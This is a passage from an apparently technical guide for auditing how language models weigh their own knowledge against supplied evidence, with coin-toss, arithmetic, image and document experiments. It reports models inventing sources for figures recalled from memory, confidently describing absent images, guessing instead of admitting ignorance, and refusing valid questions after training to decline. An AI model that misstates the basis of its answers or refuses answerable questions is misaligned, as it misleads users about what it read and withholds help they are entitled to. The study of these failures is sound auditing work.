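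The calculation depends on how the source makes its mistakes. Suppose that when the truth is B, half of the source's errors are to say A, because A is a tempting mistake. The Bayes factor then drops to 0.8/0.1 = 8, or 2.08 in log-odds, and the model should keep B with more confidence. If only one in a hundred of those errors is A, the Bayes factor rises to 400, or 5.99, and the model should switch to A. The auditor therefore has to state how the errors are distributed as well as how often they occur.

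Once the strength of the evidence is known, the auditor can estimate separate weights for the prior and the evidence:

posterior = (prior weight × prior) + (evidence weight × evidence)

Grether introduced this kind of equation in 1980 to study how people update their beliefs, and the experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) builds on it. Auditors need to check what each weight multiplies, because in that experiment's version one weight applies to a posterior that already contains the prior. Setting both weights to one would therefore count the prior twice.

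For example, the 80% source might name answers that the model had thought unlikely on two questions, with priors of −1 and −4. A calibrated model should end at 2.58 and −0.42. If the audited model instead ends at 3.08 and 1.58, its posteriors are 1.5 units apart while its priors were 3 apart, so the prior weight is 0.5. Subtracting half of each prior leaves 3.58 in both cases, which is the amount a calibrated model adds for this source, so the evidence weight is 1. The model weighted the source correctly but discounted its own prior, which made it give up an answer on the second question that it should have kept.

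To compare a model's shift with 3.58, the auditor needs repeated samples or total token probabilities, not per-token averages. The model must also act on the accuracy it is told. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferences of two small models barely responded to that accuracy.

Another option is to have the model collect evidence in a game whose rules determine how strong that evidence is. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models four buttons. One button flashed red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three flashed red half the time. Players pressed one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then had to name the biased one.

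These probabilities determine exactly how strong the evidence from each flash is. A red flash is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the button is the biased one, which adds 0.59 to the log-odds that it is. A green flash has a Bayes factor of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which subtracts 1.61, so one green flash outweighs two reds. The experimenters could therefore calculate the correct posterior after each round and compare it with the player's choice.

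This let them distinguish poor use of evidence from poor evidence. They calculated how often each player would have been right by choosing the most probable button given the flashes the player had seen. The player's inference loss is the gap between this figure and the player's actual accuracy. In eight models with adjustable reasoning, longer reasoning cut this loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but cut the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points.

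Guiomar and colleagues also fitted parameters for how players used the flashes. One measured whether a player gave too much weight to early or recent flashes. Longer reasoning usually moved models closer to even weighting. Another parameter multiplied the accumulated evidence before the final choice, much like an integration weight. It was near zero for the weakest models, so the flashes had little effect on their answers. A value above one does not necessarily mean that a player is overconfident. If a player with a value of one sees the flashes as 80% in favour of a button, it chooses that button only 80% of the time, but the best strategy is to choose it every time. Weights fitted to final choices can therefore reflect how a player decides as well as what it believes.

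### Finding the prior's weight by varying the claim

An auditor can estimate the prior's weight using a single source by having that source support different answers to the same question. Kawada and Kellis did this with arithmetic problems. For 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, a message might report that a calculator gave 137. They measured the probability the model gave each wrong value, relative to the true one, before and after a message proposing that value.

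Suppose that before any message, the model prefers 127 to 137 by 2 units and 127 to 164 by 7. If the calculator supplies the same amount of evidence whichever value it reports, a calibrated model's preference for the reported value over 127 should be 5 units stronger when the calculator reports 137 than when it reports 164. If the difference is only 2 units, the prior's weight is 0.4. The auditor doesn't need to know the strength of the calculator's evidence, because it cancels out of the difference.

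In all nine models Kawada and Kellis tested this way, the prior's weight was below one, ranging from 0.20 to 0.65. The weight also depended on who reported the value, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 for users and from 0.00 to 0.44 for tools. Gemma-4-E4B had a weight of 0.60 for users and 0.00 for tools, so after a tool reported a number, how strongly the model preferred that number to the correct one did not depend on how plausible it had found the number beforehand.

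A weight below one isn't always a fault, because the method assumes that all wrong values are equally likely errors. If the model predicts that faulty calculators give 137 more often than 164, a report of 137 is weaker evidence. A calibrated model would move less toward 137 and more toward 164, which would also narrow the gap between its confidence in the two numbers. But the weight would fall to zero only if the model predicted that the calculator's mistakes would closely match its own.

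Other experiments have found weights close to one. Guo and colleagues gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a one-sentence hint that someone thought a particular answer was right. They compared the log-odds of the suggested answer with and without the hint, using only questions where the model initially gave that answer a probability between 10% and 90%. The slope relating the two log-odds was between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model and every kind of person or animal named in the hint. These models therefore kept nearly all of their initial preference and added a roughly constant amount for the hint. The experiments differ in their tasks, in whether the models reasoned first and in how the researchers measured preferences, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in weights. An auditor should measure the prior's weight in the setting under audit instead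 of relying on a published figure.

### Combining estimates of quantities

When the answer is a quantity, an auditor can use weighted averages of prior and evidence, as in the Gaussian rule for human perception. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) built the BayesBench benchmark on this principle in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. It has four tasks: locating a marker on a line, estimating the ratio of two line lengths, estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and estimating how long a transcribed conversation lasted. In the first three, the model receives text, an image or both. Nine models gave estimates while seeing their own recent trials, which could serve as a prior for the next trial.

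People's estimates in such tasks drift toward the middle of the range they have been seeing, and some models' estimates do the same. Ma and colleagues fitted the equation

estimate = (prior weight × prior mean) + (1 − prior weight) × true value

to each model's answers. The prior weight here is a share of the total, so zero means the model ignores the prior and one means it always gives the same answer.

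Ma and colleagues then made five changes that should raise the model's prior weight, by making the evidence worse or the prior better. They applied a constant blur to the images, blurred them gradually, told the model that the data were noisy and it should take its prior into account, gave it the range of recent values, and let it see more past trials. For each change, the model scored +1 if its prior weight rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell. It scored zero if the weight was above 0.9, because it was almost ignoring the stimulus. Summing these scores over the five changes and the three tasks with images gives a Bayesian Consistency Score between −15 and 15.

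The score counts only the direction of each change. A model whose prior weight rises by 0.01 when it should rise by 0.4 gets full marks, as does one whose weight doesn't change at all. GPT-5 Mini shows why this matters, because it was poor at combining text with images even though its scores on the three tasks add up to 11.9, the highest of the nine models, and its estimates were among the most accurate.

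The problem was clearest in the path task. Ma and colleagues measured error on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 with the text description and 0.2 with the image. If we treat these as standard deviations of independent errors, the image should get 1/401 of the weight, or about 0.25%. Giving it 10% would raise the combined error to about 0.022, more than twice the error from the text alone. They found that the image still influenced GPT-5 Mini's answers when it should have had almost no effect. An accuracy test could easily miss this, because the model's errors would stay small as long as the images were reasonably good.

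When given both sources, Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its separate estimates. This is possible because the Gaussian rule gives only the best weighted average, and a model that sees both sources can combine them in other ways. A random forest described the model's answers from both sources better than any weighted average did. A simple sum predicted preferences well in the tests by Barua and colleagues, but an auditor shouldn't assume it will fit every model.

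An auditor can check the size of the adjustments by comparing a model's weights with the ones its errors justify. Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this for six models that read text and images in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* The weights changed in the right direction as the sources became more or less reliable, but only 11% to 82% as steeply as an ideal observer's would. The models also gave no weight to coarse images, while an ideal observer would have given them a small weight.

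Xie and Alanwar also found that training can lead a system to ignore a clear source. They tested versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a program that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so the program needed the instruction. When the researchers substituted an instruction for another goal in that scene, the program carried it out 97% of the time. In another set, the layout of the objects had always identified the goal during training, and the program carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time, even when the new target was in view. A different program, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of the same cases, so whether a system ignores instructions also depends on how developers train it.

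The two sets of instructions were equally easy to read, and one was redundant only because of the training. A language model could likewise learn to neglect documents if the documents in its training data mostly repeated what it already knew. Similarly, T5 came to rely on memory when its training passages often lacked the answer.

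## Testing how firmly an answer is held

Two identical answers can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, both now put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, so asking for that prediction can't distinguish them. But one more head moves the first observer to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

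Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations it is worth). "Worth" is a clearer name for the second property because an integration weight is a multiplier. Worth matters to an auditor because two models might give the same closed-book answer about a revenue figure, but reading a single page might change only one model's answer.

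### Measuring a belief's worth

An observer who starts with every bias equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, predicts heads with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Let π be the share of heads in these n old tosses, and κ the share in m new ones. After seeing both sets, the observer predicts heads with probability

(1 + nπ + mκ) / (n + m + 2)

This prediction is a straight line in π and in κ. Its slope on π is a = n / (n + m + 2), which measures how much of the old belief survives. Its slope on κ is S = m / (n + m + 2), which measures how much the new tosses contribute. The denominators cancel in the ratio, so

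worth = m × a / S = n

Li and colleagues applied this to a language model by giving it beliefs with different values of π, adding new tosses with different values of κ, and estimating the two slopes by regression. The table shows a worked example with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, using invented model answers.

| Old tosses | New tosses | Ideal observer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 25.6% | 28% |
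| 16 heads in 64 | 12 heads in 16 | 35.4% | 46% |
| 48 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 64.6% | 52% |
| 48 heads in 64 | 12 heads in 16 | 74.4% | 70% |

For the ideal observer, raising the old share of heads from 25% to 75% adds 39 percentage points to the prediction, so a is 0.39/0.5 = 0.78. The same change in the new tosses adds 9.8 percentage points, so S is 0.195. The old belief is equivalent to 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64 observations, as it should be. For the model, a is 0.48 and S is 0.36, so the belief is equivalent to only about 21 observations.

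The ratio has a practical advantage over measuring how far the answer moves, because if a model reports every probability at half its true distance from 50%, both slopes halve and the worth stays the same.

The method also works for a prior with no tosses behind it. The slope on the new tosses is then m divided by the prior's worth plus m, which gives

prior's worth = m × (1 − S) / S

An observer who treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely has a prior worth two tosses. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B gave answers that implied a prior worth 887 tosses, compared with about 20 for Qwen3-8B and about 7 for Qwen3.8-27B.

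### One set of tosses, two descriptions

Li and colleagues presented the same 64 tosses as either a record listing every outcome in order or a summary giving only the number of heads and tails. They then asked for either the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred. An ideal observer would hold the same belief, with the weight of 64 observations, in all four combinations. They tested nine open-weight models, and the table gives the results for the six Qwen models.

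| Model | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 | 40 | 56 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to the correct value of 64. The average error was a factor of 2.1 in models of up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. When asked about the next toss, the largest models gave the record and the summary similar weight, but that weight was only 21 to 32 observations.

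In a simpler comparison that needs no regression, Li and colleagues took six of the models and picked records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the added tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record, and in Qwen3-32B, they moved it equally far after both.

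The wording of the question had an even larger effect when a source reported the coin's probability of heads, which is closer to a claim in a document. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept to the reported figure whatever the new tosses showed. When asked about the next toss, it gave the same report the weight of 54 observations. For Qwen3-8B, the same change in wording reduced the report's weight from 288 observations to 10. The prompt also gave the source's past accuracy as 95% or 55%. A sensible observer would discount the less accurate source from the start and drop its figure once the tosses contradicted it. Only Qwen3-32B did both when asked about the next hundred tosses.

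Layout mattered too. Sixteen new tosses moved estimates about twice as far when the prompt stated them as a count instead of listing them. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the sequence itself, new tosses changed its output if they were on a separate line, but not if the same tosses were at the end of the old record's line.

### Writing out the counts

Li and colleagues tested three open models with reasoning, which removed most of these differences. The models then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. In their written reasoning, the models stated the old counts, added the new ones and computed a single proportion from the total.

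The answer then depended on what the model had written, including its mistakes. Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27, and answered 41% where the true count gives 42%. Qwen3.8-27B made a miscount that should have changed the answer in 183 runs, and its answer matched the written count in 179 of them. An auditor who corrects or removes a model's notes may therefore change both the answer and how firmly the model holds it.

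Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models, using only their replies. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 64 observations, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave them the weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave 67 to 72 for the record but 39 to 49 for the summary. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the question came at the end of the user's message instead of the start of the model's reply. For Qwen3-235B, that change alone raised the summary's weight relative to the record's from about equal to 2.7 times as much on the next-toss question.

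### Why the form of the evidence might matter

To explain this, Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the answer again from the text in their context each time they respond, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. How firmly a model holds an answer would then depend on what it recovers from that text.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 outcomes of a 64-toss record from everything after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 outcomes with the first 48 in view, so it could have carried a count forward. But the record's influence on the current prediction fell to 34% of its former level, and its worth fell to 29%.

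In another test, they used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity, to make models predict as if they had seen a record with more heads or more tails. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of this shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with just over 40% of the difference produced by real records. A passage about a town library, equal in length to the new tosses, left the shift in place, so the new evidence reduced the shift, rather than the added text. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the shift lasted longer than the effect of a real record. This model has a different architecture, in which most layers carry a summary state forward, so the explanation may not apply equally to every model.

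### Updating on scientific evidence

Unlike with coin tosses, nobody knows exactly how strong each scientific finding is as evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses real results from drug experiments, gene-editing screens and genetic association studies. A typical hypothesis was that a particular drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. Models stated the probability that a held-out result supported the hypothesis, first with no evidence and then with 1 to 16 related findings.

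Igoe and colleagues measure the total update separately from the starting belief by subtracting the log-odds without evidence from the log-odds with it, counting movement toward the true answer as positive. They give the result in decibans, where 10 decibans is a tenfold change in the odds and about 3 decibans is one bit. Moving from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, as does moving from 50% to 80%, so each is an update of about 6 decibans.

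Given all 16 findings, Qwen3-30B without reasoning moved an average of 4.4 decibans toward the truth, the most of any model, while Claude Opus 5 moved the least, at 1.4. But Qwen also made the least accurate forecasts, so how far a model moves does not show whether it should have moved that far.

Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with whether the hypothesis turned out to be supported. If a model's updates are the right size, a hypothesis should have ten times the odds of being supported after a rise of 10 decibans as one that began from a similar belief and barely changed. They summarise this comparison as a slope, which is one when updates are the right size and below one when they are too large. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. All the models had slopes below one. The closest to one, at 0.89, was a version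 of Qwen trained to state accurate probabilities.

Some of this apparent overreaction is noise. The researchers sampled each stated probability only once, and random changes between samples look like updates that the outcomes don't justify. But noise can't account for all of it, since a deterministic classifier they built from the same model had a slope of 0.41.

Subtracting the starting log-odds also doesn't fully remove the prior's influence if a model discounts its prior when evidence arrives, as the models did in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiment. Suppose a model starts at −4 bits, halves that prior to −2 and adds 3 bits of evidence. It ends at +1, so the measured update is 5 bits, but 2 of those bits come from discounting the prior. An auditor should check whether the measured update changes with the starting belief before treating the update as a measure of the evidence alone.

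### Attachment to a first answer

A model may also resist new evidence because it can see that it has already answered. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025 preprint; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then asked again with advice from a fictitious second model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the answer let the researchers compare Gemma's confidence before and after the advice without any memory of the first choice, a comparison that would be impossible with people.

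Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. Seeing that choice also made it more confident when the advice was blank and so gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model. Gemma wasn't simply copying its earlier answer, since in an easy task, choosing the even number, it corrected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted as its own.

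At the same time, Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem would, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, leaving the model 63% confident in its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at 37%, and it would switch. When its initial confidence was below 77%, Gemma tended to switch even if the opposing adviser had 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing on a two-way choice.

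Kumaran and colleagues had first rescaled Gemma's token probabilities to match how often it was right, so overconfident probabilities are unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. The advice came from another model, so the results alone do not establish how models respond to pushback from users.

The two tendencies can mislead an auditor in opposite directions. If the auditor asks for the manufacturer's revenue and then supplies the edited report in the same conversation, a weak memory can look strong because the model tends to stick to its first answer. Presenting the new figure in a new conversation as someone's disagreement can make a strong memory look weak. Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 followed documents less often after a real earlier turn than after a reminder of what it had said, which points to the same problem.

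### Using resistance to locate a strong prior

Measuring resistance to evidence is most useful when every closed-book sample gives the same answer, because 100 identical samples can't distinguish a 10-bit prior for $4.2 billion from a 20-bit one. The auditor can add independent sources that support $4.7 billion, each worth 6 bits, until the model changes its answer. A model that gives the sources full weight should switch at the second source if its prior is 10 bits and at the fourth if it is 20.

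However, a model with the weaker prior would also keep its answer until the fourth source if it gave each source half its proper weight. Resistance therefore suggests a strong prior but doesn't prove one, so the auditor still needs the separate estimates of prior and evidence weights. The sources must also be independent, since four press reports based on one company announcement provide little more evidence than one report.

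The coin-toss results show that an auditor comparing the firmness of two answers has to keep constant the form and position of the old and new evidence, the wording of the question, the readout, the reasoning setting, and whether the model can see an earlier answer. Otherwise the auditor may mistake the effect of presenting evidence as a list rather than a summary for a difference in what the model knows. Repeating part of the test with another wording is also worthwhile. If the ranking of answers by firmness changes, the auditor should report firmness only for the format tested.

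How far the coin results carry over depends partly on the kind of answer. For a quantity, the parallel is close. Two models may both estimate revenue at $4.2 billion, one give or take $0.1 billion and the other give or take $1 billion, and the same new figure should move the second estimate much further. The reliability of the estimate plays the same role as the number of tosses for a coin. For a choice between two fixed answers, the log-odds already express how firmly the model should hold its preference. Two calibrated models that both give $4.2 billion a probability of 80% should respond equally to the same independent evidence if they assign it the same strength. In this case, an auditor can miss differences in firmness by looking only at the top answer or by using a readout that cannot distinguish high probabilities.

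The origin of the belief also matters. Li and colleagues mostly studied beliefs that came from text in the prompt, which the model could reread. They did not test facts learned in training, such as a remembered revenue figure, where the model has no text to reread. Kumaran and colleagues did use factual questions, and a statistical model they fitted to Gemma's answers on one set of these also predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems. This is some evidence that attachment to a first answer and overreaction to disagreement are not limited to one task, but the questions were all multiple choice.

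Li and colleagues suggest a more direct test for beliefs acquired in training. Researchers would train two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other on the target probability itself. They would then see whether contradictory evidence changes both predictions at the same rate.

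## Detecting confabulated answers and confabulated sources

In the experiments on firmness, models had real evidence to weigh. In everyday use, when an upload fails or a report lacks the figure the user wants, the model may answer as though it had read the figure. It may also read a complete report and then misstate where its answer came from.

### Taking the evidence away

An auditor can test whether a model answers as if it had evidence that is missing by asking a question such as "What revenue does the attached report give for 2017?" without attaching a report. The model should point out that no report is attached. It may also give the figure it remembers, as long as it makes clear that the figure comes from memory. In the closed-book test, the question does not mention a report, so a plain "$4.2 billion" is acceptable.

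In a harder test, the auditor attaches the report but deletes the revenue figure, so the model has to detect that the figure is missing from a document that otherwise looks complete. The auditor must also delete anything from which the model could calculate the figure, such as the revenues of individual divisions, or the previous year's revenue together with the growth rate. Finally, the auditor can edit the report to show $4.7 billion, to test whether the model reads the figure when the report contains one.

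The table shows five possible patterns of answers and what each implies.

| No report | Figure deleted | Figure edited to $4.7 billion | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that there is no report | Points out that the figure is missing | "$4.7 billion, page 38" | The model reads the report and notices when evidence is missing |
| Points out that there is no report | "$4.2 billion, page 38" | "$4.7 billion, page 38" | It notices a missing document, but fills a missing fact from memory and invents the source |
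| "$4.2 billion, according to the report" | "$4.2 billion, page 38" | "$4.7 billion, page 38" | It reads the figure if there is one, and otherwise presents a memory as something it read |
| "$4.2 billion, according to the report" | "$4.2 billion, page 38" | "$4.2 billion, page 38" | It answers from memory throughout, with a false citation |
| A different figure on each run | A different figure on each run | "$4.7 billion, page 38" | It has no usable memory and invents a figure when the report lacks one |

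The auditor needs all three tests because the edit produces the same answer in four of the five rows, and withholding the report does not distinguish the third row from the fourth. In the fourth row, the model may have read the edited figure and rejected it as implausible. That could justify the answer but not the citation, because page 38 no longer supports the answer.

### Images that were never there

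Models that accept text and images often answer questions about images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including medical scans and works of art, and gave them to models without any image. Every frontier model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmarks, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

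The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall and included heart attacks and melanoma. A photograph that fails to upload could therefore lead to an alarming diagnosis.

Confabulated answers can also be right. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks of image understanding, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It outperformed the frontier models and radiologists on new questions from the same collection, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from human-written ones. So a correct answer or a convincing description doesn't show that a model used the image.

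A model's accuracy without the image also depends on how the prompt is worded. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. An auditor who measures the prior only by asking for a guess will therefore underestimate how much the model can answer without the image.

Another problem with discarding the questions that models can answer without the image is that a model may score below chance on the rest. The researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% of a microscopy benchmark. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, compared with 61.5% on the full set. Choosing at random among the five options would give 20%.

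The filter explains part of this drop. It keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text, so many of the remaining questions resemble cue conflicts between the prior and the image. It also removes many questions by luck, since if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The low score therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5.1 reads a typical image.

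### The wrong image, and the cost of caution

An upload may also contain the wrong image, such as another patient's X-ray. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested 1,000 questions from ten fields with the correct image, a black one, and wrong ones from the same field and from another field. They counted an answer as a mirage if the model treated an invalid image as support, instead of pointing out the problem or describing what the image really showed.

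Ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the invalid images. The true rates are probably lower, because people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of the mirages the automatic judge flagged. Larger models did better but still failed often. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate was 45% with 7 billion parameters and 28% with 72 billion.

The researchers then trained the models to decline when the image was black or wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

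| Image | Response counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Unnecessary refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training almost eliminated mirages for black images, but it helped much less with wrong images from the same field and made the model refuse valid questions more often. In one run with InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9% overall, but the model declined to answer 44.3% of questions that came with the correct image. An auditor should report unnecessary refusals alongside unsupported answers, because a model can avoid every mirage by refusing every question.

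Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. During training, a model that ignores the image does worse per question by at least

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. If the question alone leaves 1.2 bits of uncertainty about the answer and the image reduces this to 1 bit, ignoring the image costs as little as 0.2 bits. Training sets also rarely include absent or mismatched images, so a model pays no penalty for answering confidently when it gets one.

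Experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B support this account. On a separate set of 500 questions, further training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding unanswerable questions about correct images, which the model had to decline, still left the rate at 77.3%. The rate fell to 6.1% when the training included black and wrong images for which the model had to decline to answer.

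With documents, the auditor can attach the manufacturer's 2016 report or a competitor's 2017 report, the equivalent of a wrong image from the same field, and ask for the manufacturer's 2017 revenue.

### Images that contradict expectations

A model may also receive the right image but report what such images usually show. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five leading models of the time to count the legs, stripes or other altered parts. The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17% on the altered ones, where about 76% of their answers matched the usual number. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

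The perfect score on ordinary images shows that the models recognised the subjects, but not that they could count, because a model can give the right number of legs for a normal puma from memory alone. On the altered puma, "four" could come from a very strong prior or from vision too poor to make out the fifth leg.

Vo and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that poor visual perception fully explains the errors. Simple classifiers could recover the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the output of the models' image-processing components. Removing the background also raised the language models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of typical answers from 76% to 35%. Without a background, an image gives fewer clues to what the object usually looks like, although counting may also be easier.

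A model's expectation can also come from the input itself rather than from training. Another test used grids of dots or tally marks that followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and asked how many marks were in that cell. The models' answers matched the surrounding pattern 43% of the time. An auditor who edits one figure in a table should therefore check whether the model can reconstruct the original figure from the others.

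A newer benchmark, from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), separates answers that match the image, answers that match the usual expectation, and all others. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts first reminded the models of the usual fact, so these figures may overstate the problem in ordinary use. Cropping or enlarging the altered part helped these two models, but it had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

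Counting the other answers separately also keeps auditors from concluding that such a remedy worked just because typical answers became less common. If enlarging the image reduces typical answers from 50% to 30% but accuracy stays at 40%, the model is giving vaguer answers or making different errors without reading the image any better.

### Semantic entropy

When a model has nothing to base an answer on, it may give a different one each time. Farquhar and colleagues used this in a 2024 paper in *Nature* to detect confabulations. Their measure, semantic entropy, is the amount of disagreement in meaning among repeated answers. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

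1. Ask the same question K times, with a temperature above zero so that the answers can vary.
2. Use a language-inference model to compare the answers, and group two together if each implies the other. "$4.2 billion" and "4,200 million dollars" belong in one group.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by K to get its share, p.
4. Add up −p × log₂ p over all the groups.

Suppose the auditor asks for the revenue of three companies, ten times each, without supplying a report.

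| Ten answers | Shares of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Four different figures | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.85 bits |
| The correct figure every time | 100% | 0 |
| The same wrong figure every time | 100% | 0 |

The measure flags the company for which the model gave arbitrary figures, but it cannot tell the other two apart. A model that learned a widely repeated misprint would give the wrong figure every time and score zero. *HalluScan* interprets low semantic entropy as a sign of factual grounding, but low entropy shows only that the answers agree. As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, the score depends only on the model's own distribution of answers, so it doesn't compare them with the facts.

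The same limit applies to altered images. If a model shown a five-legged puma reports four legs in nine out of ten samples and five legs in the other, its semantic entropy is only 0.47 bits. The entropy would be the same if nine answers were right and one was wrong.

High semantic entropy doesn't always mean that the model is inventing answers. A question about "revenue" may be ambiguous if the company reports it both before and after excise duties. Refusals also form their own group, so five answers of "$4.2 billion" and five of "I don't know" produce 1 bit of entropy without any invented figure. The auditor should count refusals separately.

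An auditor learns more by measuring semantic entropy both with and without the report. If the answers vary without the report but agree on the report's figure when the model can read it, the report probably supplied the answer. If the answers agree in both conditions, the auditor still has to edit the figure to find out whether the model used the report or its prior knowledge.

### How often current models guess

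The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + refusals)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates in December 2026 were about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

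Models can guess less without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September 2026 that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, the rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had not dropped.

A high hallucination rate does not necessarily make a model's answers less trustworthy, because the rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. If we ignore partly correct answers, GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of all questions and Haiku on 22%. Haiku avoided many errors by declining more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable, with 58% wrong compared with 56% for GPT-5.

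Not every wrong answer is a guess. A model may have a firm but false memory of a fact, and a single answer isn't enough to tell the two apart. Repeating the questions the model gets wrong and measuring the semantic entropy of its answers would help.

### A comparison with human hallucinations

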